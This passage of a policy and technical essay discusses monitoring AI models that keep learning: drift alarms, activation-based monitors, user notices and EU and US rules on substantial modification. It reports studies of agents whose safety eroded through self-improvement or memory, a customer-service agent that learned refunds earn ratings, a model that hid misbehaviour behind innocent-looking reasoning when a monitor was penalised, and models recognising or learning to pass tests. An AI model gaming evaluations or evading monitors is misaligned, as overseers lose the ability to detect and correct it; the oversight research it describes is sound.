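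Approximate methods are faster because they adjust the current weights until the model stops showing the unwanted behaviour. The Initiative doubts that anyone can do this reliably, though it did not report an experiment of its own. Tests can also mislead, because a trait may persist in a model that no longer shows it, as in the chain of owl-loving models. A developer could try to prove cryptographically that it has carried out an unlearning procedure, but Liu and Sharma include a 2025 scheme for verifiable unlearning among the proof-based methods they consider usually too slow to be practical.

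A developer can still use approximate unlearning as a stopgap while it retrains the model. It should test the result under several system prompts, and again after the next few updates in case the behaviour returns.

### What to tell users

People who use a model every day learn when to trust it, and an update can make that experience misleading. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) is named for cases where users can't understand why the same input now gets a different answer. The paper rejects announcing every update, because users would stop reading the notices, but it also rejects announcing none.

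They propose that the developer measure several aspects of the model's behaviour when it is first deployed and again after each update, and notify users when the differences from the original measurements add up to more than a set threshold. Suppose CodeBot originally offered an edit for 80% of requests and refused 5% of harmless ones, and users accepted 60% of its suggestions. After several updates, the figures are 77%, 7% and 61%. The differences add up to 6 points, so with a threshold of 5 points, the developer would notify users even if no single update changed much.

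Under this rule, once a model has moved past the threshold, every later update triggers another notice unless the model moves back. For Composer, that could mean almost five notices a day. It would be better to measure the difference from the version users last heard about. The developer would still need the fixed reference model for its safety limits.

An overall figure can also hide a change that matters to one group. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a hospital program that advises where to send stroke patients. An update makes it slightly more accurate overall, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors in an emergency have no time to read technical documents, so they propose an on-screen banner: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." A doctor can tap it for a comparison, while managers get a summary and auditors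 get the full log. The system also records that the hospital has received the notice. Otherwise, a doctor could make a mistake a few days after an update without having been told what changed, even though the hospital and the software company may both have followed the rules.

The example is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't test whether doctors read such banners. Users tend to approve Claude Code's requests without much attention, which suggests that notices should be rare and specific. A notice for CodeBot might read, "Since 10 March, CodeBot has asked a question before some edits that it used to make directly." A rollback should come with a notice too, because users may have adjusted to the version it removes.

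### The privacy cost of keeping the data

Tracing a fault, rerunning a segment of training and retraining without a bad batch all require the original data. For a model that learns from its users, that data consists of conversations, which may contain passwords, a client's code or medical details. Keeping them for years makes the log more useful, but it also increases the amount of private data that could be stolen.

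The developer can delete a conversation and keep its hash to check whether a later copy is genuine, but can't train a model on the hash. A plain hash also doesn't hide a short message well, because someone can hash likely messages until one matches. Adding a long secret random number to each message before hashing it prevents this. Liu and Sharma's system lets anyone who has a text check whether the model trained on it. With this system, a user could find out whether a company had broken a promise not to use their data, but someone with a stolen conversation could also confirm that it was genuine.

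A reasonable compromise is to keep the conversations until the next batch review and audit are over, then delete all of them except the audited segments and any batches under investigation. The drawback is that if a fault comes to light a year later, staff can return to an old checkpoint but can't find the conversation that caused the fault or retrain without it. Deleting conversations also doesn't change the weights already trained on them. If a user withdraws consent, the developer needs to know which checkpoints were trained on that person's data, so it has to keep a list linking users to batches and protect that list as carefully as the conversations.

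## Watching for drift and deciding when to stop

A developer who deletes conversations after each audit can trace a fault to its source only if someone notices the fault before the deletion, and gradual faults are the hardest to notice in time. Developers can track measurements of the model over time and set an alarm for when one moves too far. They also need to decide in advance how they will respond to an alarm, since a team under pressure to release may otherwise find a reason to wait for more evidence before acting.

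### Behavioural drift and data drift

A model can start doing worse because its weights have changed or because the world has. In behavioural drift, a model's behaviour gradually moves away from the reference model's. In data drift, the requests or their right answers change, as when a software library removes a function. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, points out that data drift can degrade a system even if nobody has changed its code, data or model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that tools, stored documents and refusal rules can change too.

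To separate the two kinds of drift, the developer can run both the reference model and the current model on both old and new requests. These failure rates are invented:

| | January's requests | June's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 5% |
| Current model | 3% | 4% |

On January's requests, the current model fails 1 point more often than the reference model, which is behavioural drift. The reference model hasn't changed, so the rise in its failure rate from 2% to 5% is data drift. A chart of live results would show only that failures had doubled from 2% to 4%. Staff who saw that chart might restore the reference model, which would raise failures to 5%.

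### What each monitor can detect

| Monitor | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | Behavioural drift, because the inputs stay the same | Data drift, and any behaviour the prompts don't cover |
| Live outcomes, such as whether users keep an edit | Both kinds of drift, in real use | Which kind it is, and harm that users don't notice |
| User complaints | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Habits that users enjoy, such as flattery |
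| Distance from the reference model's outputs | Broad changes, including ones nobody expected | Whether a change is good or bad, and changes on rare requests |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a request) | Movement in a known trait, sometimes before answers show it | Traits that nobody has learned to measure |

Fixed test prompts are the easiest to connect to an alarm because the developer can run them on every checkpoint and compare the results directly.

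### How a cumulative-sum alarm works

The simplest alarm is a fixed limit, such as a failure rate of 4%. It looks at each result separately, so it ignores a long run of results that are all slightly bad. A cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds such results up:

*S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − baseline − k)*

Here x(t) is the failure rate at update t, the baseline is the reference model's failure rate, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at 0, and the alarm goes off when S rises above a threshold h. Good results reduce S but can't take it below zero, so a long run of them doesn't hide a later decline.

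If a model's failure rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.05 points with each update, it reaches the 4% limit at update 40, which is 8.3 days at one update every five hours. With k = 0.25 and h = 2 points, the first five updates add nothing to the sum. Update 6 adds 0.05, and each later update adds 0.05 more than the one before. The sum is 1.8 after update 13 and 2.25 after update 14, so the alarm comes after 2.9 days, when the failure rate is only 2.7%.

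Staff can also use the sum to decide roughly where to start looking in the log. It was last at zero at update 5, so the decline had probably begun by update 6. In this example the decline began a little earlier, but the allowance k offset the first few increases.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the allowance, k, to half the size of the shift that matters most, so a k of 0.25 suits a lasting jump of 0.5 points. For a given rate of false alarms, no other value of k detects a jump of that size sooner on average. The developer then chooses h based on how many false alarms the staff can handle.

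### The price in false alarms

Test results vary by chance. An unchanged model that fails 2% of the time will fail 10 of 500 test prompts on average, but 7 or 13 failures would not be unusual. A few unlucky results close together can push the sum above the threshold even though the model has not changed. Statisticians call the expected number of tests before an alarm the average run length. As the software company SAS explains, it should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift.

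The table gives approximate figures for 500 prompts per checkpoint, k = 0.25 and 1,752 updates a year. The last column is for the gradual decline above, without noise.

| Threshold h | Updates between false alarms | False alarms a year | Alarm for the gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 70 | 25 | Update 14 |
| 3 points | 260 | 7 | Update 16 |
| 4 points | 880 | 2 | Update 18 |

With the lowest threshold, staff would investigate a false alarm every two weeks. *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) warns that even an average of 100 observations between false alarms may be too few if each alarm leads to a new evaluation or retraining. Raising the threshold h from 2 to 4 points prevents more than nine in ten of these false alarms and delays the real alarm by only 20 hours.

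Noise also makes the fixed limit trip sooner than it did in the first example. With 500 prompts, it has an even chance of tripping by about update 19, when the true failure rate is still just under 3%, because an unlucky test pushes the measured rate to 4%. It would also produce five or six false alarms a year on an unchanged model. The cumulative alarm with h = 4 is slightly faster and gives fewer than half as many false alarms, a useful gain but much smaller than in the noise-free comparison.

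Larger tests help, but running 5,000 prompts on every checkpoint would take nearly 8 million more answers a year. Staff can instead keep the small test and the low threshold, and run 5,000 new prompts only after an alarm. If they treat an alarm as real when more than 2.5% of the new answers fail, an unchanged model has about a 0.6% chance of failing the retest. Retesting would reduce false alarms from 25 a year to about one every six years, and would take 125,000 extra answers a year. A model with a true failure rate of 2.7% would fail the retest about 80% of the time, and if it passed by luck, the sum would start building up again.

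Experiments on language models support adding up evidence across tokens, but also show that this can slow detection if the alarm uses the wrong model of the noise. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares alarms meant to go off when a model starts making things up mid-answer. At equal false-alarm rates, a cumulative alarm that had learned from examples took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onsets it caught, while an alarm that judged each token separately took 31. A cumulative alarm that wrongly assumed the measurements followed bell curves took 41.

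Alarm settings may not carry over between models either. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a cumulative alarm tuned on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. One difficulty was that quality began to decline at the first turn, before the period that was supposed to show normal behaviour. The models' weights were fixed and the drift occurred within conversations, but a model that keeps learning poses the same problem. Its developer should take the baseline from the reference model, not from the first weeks in service, when the model may already be drifting.

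### Agents that change as they improve themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that improve themselves through experience. They call it "misevolution" when this self-improvement leads to unintended harm. They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

To study changes to the weights, researchers trained two small Qwen models for 200 steps with a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. They tested the models on harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually, although the models' self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

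A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused far fewer requests for harmful code once it had notes from earlier work, even though its weights had not changed. The agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and wrote down strategies for itself. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the notes to 54.4% with them in its input. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and not as rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

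Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60, soon after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It had apparently learned that refunds earn good ratings. Each test had only ten queries, too few to reveal a small decline before the collapse.

A cumulative alarm suits the gradual decline in the self-trained models. The delay in detecting a sudden collapse depends mostly on how often the developer tests, since any reasonable alarm would go off at the next test. The memory results also mean that the developer has to test the model with the notes it uses in service, because tests of the weights alone would have shown no change in either agent.

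These are experiments, and there is less evidence from commercial products. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Providers can replace the model behind a name without telling anyone, so outsiders can't tell what caused the change.

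### Distance from the reference model as a warning

No developer can test every old skill after every update, but developers may be able to estimate forgetting from the new task alone. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how far a model's outputs on its new task had moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, and found that this distance predicted how much the model had forgotten about other tasks.

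Researchers trained dozens of copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning and others by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating example answers. The researchers then tested the copies on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old skills, while those that imitated examples lost more as they got better at the new task.

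Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the answers come from. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more likely, so the model tends to stay close to where it started. Training on examples written by someone else can move it much further.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so the network could answer 2 or 8 for an image of a 4. The researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to what the network already tended to answer, and trained it to imitate those. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on how far training moves a network from its earlier answers than on the training method.

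The distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) later found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. In that study, a greater distance did not always mean more forgetting.

Distance is therefore a reasonable trigger for further tests but a poor measure of damage. Shenfeld and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring for a model like Composer, which learns by reinforcement learning from its own outputs. But those results cover general skills, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's forgetting experiment showed that a model can keep such skills while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests.

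### Reading a model's internal activations

A developer with access to a model's activations can also check whether they are moving towards an unwanted trait. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced one way to do this, called persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that separates answers showing a trait, such as malice or flattery, from answers that don't.

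In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from seven such directions, including harmlessness, honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions that either expressed the trait or contradicted it, and recorded its average internal state in each case. The direction is the difference between the two averages. At each later checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average state had moved along each direction.

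The calculation is easy to follow for a model whose internal state is just two numbers. Say the state averages (3, 1) under harmless instructions and (0, 5) under harmful ones. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). If the original model's average state on neutral prompts is (2, 2), its position along this direction is

*0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4*

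A later checkpoint with an average state of (1.5, 3) has a position of −1.5, so it has moved 1.1 units towards the harmful end. A real model's state has thousands of numbers instead of two.

Nghiem and colleagues used some training runs to learn how the seven movements relate to misaligned answers, then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from 36 other runs. In 217 of these checkpoints, more than 6% of answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four of them and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones. A version that used only a persona vector for "evil" missed eight and wrongly flagged 64 (25.5%) of the safe ones. In a further experiment, training on harmless advice about extreme sports also moved the models a long way, but didn't make them misaligned. The pattern of movement across several traits therefore carries information that the size of the movement does not, which may explain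 why one direction isn't enough.

The monitor seldom gave early warning. In 24 runs that became misaligned, it went off before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that it takes little compute, so it can screen every checkpoint and leave the compute-heavy behavioural tests for the suspicious ones.

It also needs recalibration when the training method changes. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on models trained with LoRA and then tested it on models trained by adjusting all the weights, it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints. On an unfamiliar model with 14 billion weights, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before they recalibrated it and 16.4% afterward. It was unreliable for models that were misaligned at the start. Nobody has shown that it works for reinforcement learning, which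 is how Composer learns.

Kaplan provides better evidence that looking inside a model can reveal something ordinary tests miss. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, then asked questions to test whether the model would seek more resources or access than a task needs. When three quarters of the advice was harmful and the model reasoned before answering, it gave acceptable answers about as often as a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. The model's internal activations shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

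A developer without access to activations could have found this drift by testing with reasoning both on and off. This precaution takes little effort, and it matters because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately and tested only two small models, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a more ambitious check, which would test whether the mechanisms behind a model's refusals survive each round of learning. If researchers had found the 50 internal features that implement refusal, they could check those after every batch of updates instead of trying large numbers of prompts. The Initiative hopes such checks would show a mechanism weakening before the model's answers changed.

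It also says that "we don't have these tools yet". Existing methods for mapping a model's mechanisms assume that the model stays the same. Some researchers have begun to track changes during training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared a model's internal features with those it had at the start after every 400 training examples. But a change in a feature doesn't show whether the model would still refuse a dangerous request. For now, a developer should use internal readings to decide what to test next, and should never release a checkpoint just because those readings look normal.

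### How monitoring can fail

A model that keeps learning can learn the tests used to evaluate it. If CodeBot's developer sends 500 test prompts through the ordinary service for each of the year's 1,752 updates, the records will contain 876,000 test entries. Unless the developer labels and removes them, the model will train on them as if they were real conversations. The Initiative warns that a continuously evaluated model could learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe.

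Even if a test's text never reaches the training data, the test can leak into training when the developer uses a monitor's verdict in the reward. Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalised a model whenever a second model detected misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The first model kept misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. Developers should therefore keep at least one monitor entirely out of training.

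Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Kaplan cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to know it was being tested. In his own study, two AI judges rated how much each question looked like a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed as much drift as the others, but he could not rule out that recognising tests had affected the results. A developer can reduce the risk by replaying real requests, with users' consent, and by comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in normal use. If CodeBot refuses 97% of harmful requests in tests but only 80% of similar ones from users, the test results don't reflect its normal behaviour.

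An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of CodeBot's users write in an uncommon programming language, and an update raises their failure rate from 2% to 12%. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.2%. That increase is within the allowance of 0.25 points, so the cumulative alarm might never go off. Averaging over different behaviours can also hide changes. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's study, an overall score for seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although two of them had clearly shifted.

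The usual remedy is a separate alarm for each group, but with h = 4, alarms for 50 groups would produce about 100 false alarms a year. Raising h to about 7.3 points brings the total back to two a year. At that setting, the jump to 12% would still set off the alarm at the first test, and the gradual decline from the earlier example would set it off at update 22 instead of 18. The greater burden is testing, because 500 prompts for each of 50 groups means 25,000 prompts per checkpoint.

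*KAISEN* (2026) tested cumulative alarms meant to detect when medical software becomes unfair to one group of patients. None of the three thresholds it tried detected the change in all 48 simulated runs. With the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from runs that shared one of the three random seeds, and seven of the eight misses came from runs that shared another seed. The paper therefore recommends no standard threshold. It advises developers to decide how many false alarms they can accept, calibrate the alarm on their own users, and recalibrate it when those users change.

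### From an alarm to a decision

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes unusually specific rules for what should happen after an alarm. OpenAI introduced the rules in August 2026. They apply to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, they cover any use with tools.

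Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or unauthorised access. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a critical security boundary is at risk, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can clear the alert within another 30 minutes.

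These rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to stop. The rules are stricter than the long-task monitor OpenAI described in July, which pauses a session and lets the user decide whether to continue.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, not to the computing used to adjust their weights. The company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that monitoring is also limited because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

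The rules cover what agents do during a session, not how a model's weights drift between checkpoints. An agent that breaks into a server should set off an alert, but a model that gets slightly more flattering every week would not. The detectors may also become less accurate as the weights change, as Nghiem and colleagues' monitor did when the training changed. A developer whose model keeps learning needs separate rules for drift and should retest its detectors whenever it replaces the reference model.

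Drift leaves more time for a decision than a break-in does, but it requires two decisions. Stopping training prevents the next version from getting worse, but users still have the current one. Staff must also decide whether to leave it in service or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Rules for CodeBot could look like this, with invented time limits:

| Signal | Who hears about it, and when | What happens until someone decides |
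|---|---|---|
| Cumulative alarm on coding quality | Engineer on call, before the next release | Hold the release and retest on new prompts |
| Cumulative alarm or sudden jump on harmful requests | Safety lead and engineer on call, within 30 minutes | Stop training and releases, retest, and restore the last good version if the retest confirms the problem |
| Internal activations move but answers don't | Safety testers, the same day | Hold the release and test with several system prompts, and with reasoning on and off |
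| Live outcomes get worse but fixed tests don't | Whoever approved the description of expected users, within a day | Keep the current version and run the reference model on recent requests |
| Several similar complaints of serious harm | Safety lead, within 30 minutes | Hold releases and turn the complaints into a test |

The default matters most at night and on weekends, when there may be nobody available to decide. Holding a release does little harm, because users keep a version that already works. Restoring an old checkpoint can do harm if the real cause is data drift, so the rules require a retest first. If a retest on harmful requests is inconclusive, releases should stay on hold, for the same reason that OpenAI's staff have to pause when they can't clear an alert.

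Someone outside the training team should decide when to resume and record the evidence for clearing the alarm. That person can reset the sum to zero but should not change the baseline. In the gradual example, the alarm goes off when the failure rate reaches 2.7%. If staff made 2.7% the new baseline, the next alarm would come at 3.4%. If they raised the baseline after every alarm, the failure rate would reach 9% by the tenth, less than a month into the decline.

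## When an update must be reported or assessed again under the law

A developer can move its own baseline or quietly drop its own alarm, but it can't waive the duties that AI laws impose. These laws were mostly written for finished products, and the test is whether a change is large enough to make the product new. For a model that changes every few hours, the answer depends on which earlier version it is compared with, and the laws often don't specify which one to use.

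### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves.

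A "substantial modification" after the sale requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43(4) applies the same idea to high-risk systems that keep learning. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule, adds that the provider must have assessed the change at that time. This rule is the EU's closest equivalent to the FDA's predetermined change control plan.

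Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies these rules to a retailer's recruitment software. The staff retrain it periodically on the past twelve months of applications, which may slightly change its accuracy for some demographic groups relative to others. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to write that assessment. A plan containing only the sentence "the model will learn from new applications" would cover almost any change, so the exemption protects people only if the plan sets limits.

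Those limits can also miss a large total change if they apply only to each update. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists men 2 percentage points more often than women, and its plan allows a gap of up to 5 points. The tool is updated every five hours, and each update widens the gap by 0.005 points. The gap reaches the limit after 600 updates, or 125 days, and the next update falls outside the plan. If the updates continued for a year, the gap would reach 10.8 points. If the plan had instead limited the change in each update to 0.1 points, all 1,752 updates that year would have stayed within it.

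The provider could still be breaking the law in that case, because Article 43(4) waives only the new assessment, not the requirements. Schnurr also reads the exemption as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment. But without a new assessment, someone has to discover the problem another way.

Three other articles are meant to help with that. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. For example, if the recruitment tool shortlists fewer women, recruiters hire fewer of them, and the next checkpoint has fewer examples of successful women to learn from.

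Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. It doesn't specifically require a record of every checkpoint, such as the one described earlier for CodeBot. Providers must normally keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If staff discovered the gap only at the end of the year, the company might already have lawfully deleted the logs from the months when it passed the limit.

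Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check whether it still complies. Where relevant, this includes its interaction with other AI systems. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses several systems from different companies. One estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm about a patient on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it and neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

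Testing an update on a few users is a sensible precaution in a batch review, but the Act may not exempt it. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing "in real-world conditions". Providers of high-risk systems can use a separate procedure for such tests. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, so it is unclear when a provider testing a new version must meet all the Act's duties.

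### When the high-risk rules apply

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale by 2 September 2027. In June 2026, it was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

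Systems already on sale before these dates are exempt unless they undergo "significant changes in their designs", though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether new weights change a system's design. If they do, a recruitment tool updated every five hours could lose its exemption on the first day the new rules apply. Otherwise, the tool could keep learning outside the rules for years, even after every weight had changed. A reasonable reading would treat routine updates as part of the old design until the system behaves very differently from how it did on the date the rules began to apply. To measure that difference, the provider would need to keep and test a checkpoint from that date.

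### The one-third test for general-purpose models

A coding assistant such as CodeBot isn't normally high-risk, so the rules above don't apply to it, but the provider of its underlying model may still have duties. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that obligations for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. These providers must keep technical documentation, and providers of the most capable models must also assess risks.

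Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the threshold is 10²⁴, and a fine-tuning job of 10²¹ operations uses a thousandth of that. A company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification, such as adding information about its new training data to the existing documentation. If the original developer trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model.

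A company that modifies someone else's model every five hours will soon ask whether its updates count separately or together. If each takes 5 × 10²⁰ operations, a year of them adds up to

*1,752 × 5 × 10²⁰ ≈ 8.8 × 10²³ operations*

or 29% of the original training. Taken together, the updates would cross the line at about the 2,000th, in the fourteenth month. Taken separately, they never would. The one-third figure alone doesn't settle which is right.

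Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, object to the measure itself. According to a summary by Afdideh and colleagues, they argue that it may miss techniques that change behaviour substantially with very little computing, such as editing a stored fact. The experiments on insecure code support this argument, since DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned within about 40 gradient steps.

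The test has practical advantages. A company can work out in advance whether it will exceed the threshold, and small firms that adapt a model for their customers don't take on duties designed for its developer. A behavioural test would be hard to make as predictable. But the amount of computing used is a poor guide to risk in both directions, since a company could also use a great deal of computing to teach a model a new language without making the model any more dangerous. The threshold is useful for deciding who must keep documentation, but it shouldn't determine whether the modified model needs testing.

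### What the Code of Practice requires after an update

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. A signatory writes a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. Systemic risks are risks of very serious harm, such as the model helping someone make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The signatory must revise the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, for example if further training has changed what the model can do.

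If the developer deliberately changed the model, it must finish the new risk assessment before putting the changed version on the market. Otherwise, it has a reasonable time after learning of the problem. The Code doesn't say which rule applies to a routine checkpoint. Nobody intended the checkpoint's new behaviour, but somebody decided to release it or approved the program that releases it. It seems right to treat the release as deliberate, since the developer could have held it back. But few full risk assessments could be finished in five hours, so the developer would have to stop releasing checkpoints until the assessment was finished.

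For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI applies these exceptions if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer.

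The first exception suits a model that changes gradually, because the model is compared with the one in the last report rather than with the previous checkpoint. The second exception does not suit such a model, because if every checkpoint is slightly better than the one before, the developer is always less than a month from releasing a more capable model. Read literally, the exception would never end. A regulator would probably reject that reading, but it would be better to limit the exception to cases where the more capable model gets its own full report.

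The Code also requires signatories to decide who is responsible for managing these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer that updates its model often could use these categories to make one person responsible for asking whether the updates, taken together, have undermined the report.

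### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the one-third test, it explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A year of updates like those above would add less than 1% of that threshold, so updates would bring few models under the law.

For models already above the threshold, the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define how much modification is substantial, but it requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide this. A developer could lawfully choose a test that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, although anyone who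 read the framework could object.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach to new and modified models. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on the size of an update, so it is the only duty in these laws that works the same way for a changing model as for a fixed one. But it applies only after something has gone badly wrong, and an assistant that grew slightly more flattering each week would probably never cause an incident that either state requires a developer to report.

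### When developers test again by their own rules

Because the laws leave so much to developers, developers' own rules for when to reassess a model matter. OpenAI says that it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, or when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. These tests help OpenAI decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. This is sensible for frequent updates, but it is optional, and OpenAI's framework sets no numerical threshold for a material change.

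Earlier frameworks were more specific. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one the company had fully assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). It also required an assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

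The clauses on accumulated fine-tuning would have worked well for a model that changes slowly, because they required testing whether or not anyone had noticed a change. Both companies have since rewritten their rules. Anthropic's February 2026 policy relies on risk reports every three to six months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for another assessment of a released model when it gains meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Google DeepMind's rule does not cover a model that has gained no capabilities but has become more likely to use the ones it has.

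### One model over a year of updates

The table applies these rules to a model that gets a new checkpoint every five hours during 2028, with no single large update. It uses the numbers from the examples above.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the model ranks job applicants | Logging and monitoring all year, and a new assessment once a change leaves the plan and affects compliance, possibly after 125 days | Whether a plan may limit only the change in each update |
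| AI Act, if the same tool was on sale before December 2027 | No high-risk duties until its design changes significantly | Whether new weights change the design |
| One-third test, if another company made the original model | Nothing for any single update | Whether the updates count together, which would make the company a provider in month 14 |
| Code of Practice, if the model is among the developer's most capable | A report update every six months unless an exception applies, and an earlier one if the case for safety fails | Whether a routine checkpoint is a deliberate change |
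| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, if the model is above the computing threshold | A public report with any substantially modified version | Which earlier version to compare it with |
| OpenAI's framework | A six-monthly decision on the report, and possibly lighter tests at each release | How much change is material |

A developer that compared each checkpoint with the previous one could go the year without a new conformity assessment or transparency report, while a developer that compared each checkpoint with the last fully assessed version might need both. Lawmakers could remove most of this difference by requiring comparison with the last fully assessed version. The EBA's proposal for bank models, which treats modifications of the same nature as one change, shows that regulators can write such a rule.

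It would not help with a coding assistant built on a less capable model, to which few of these duties apply. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare a later version with. A developer would first have to create one, for example by fully evaluating a reference model before learning begins.

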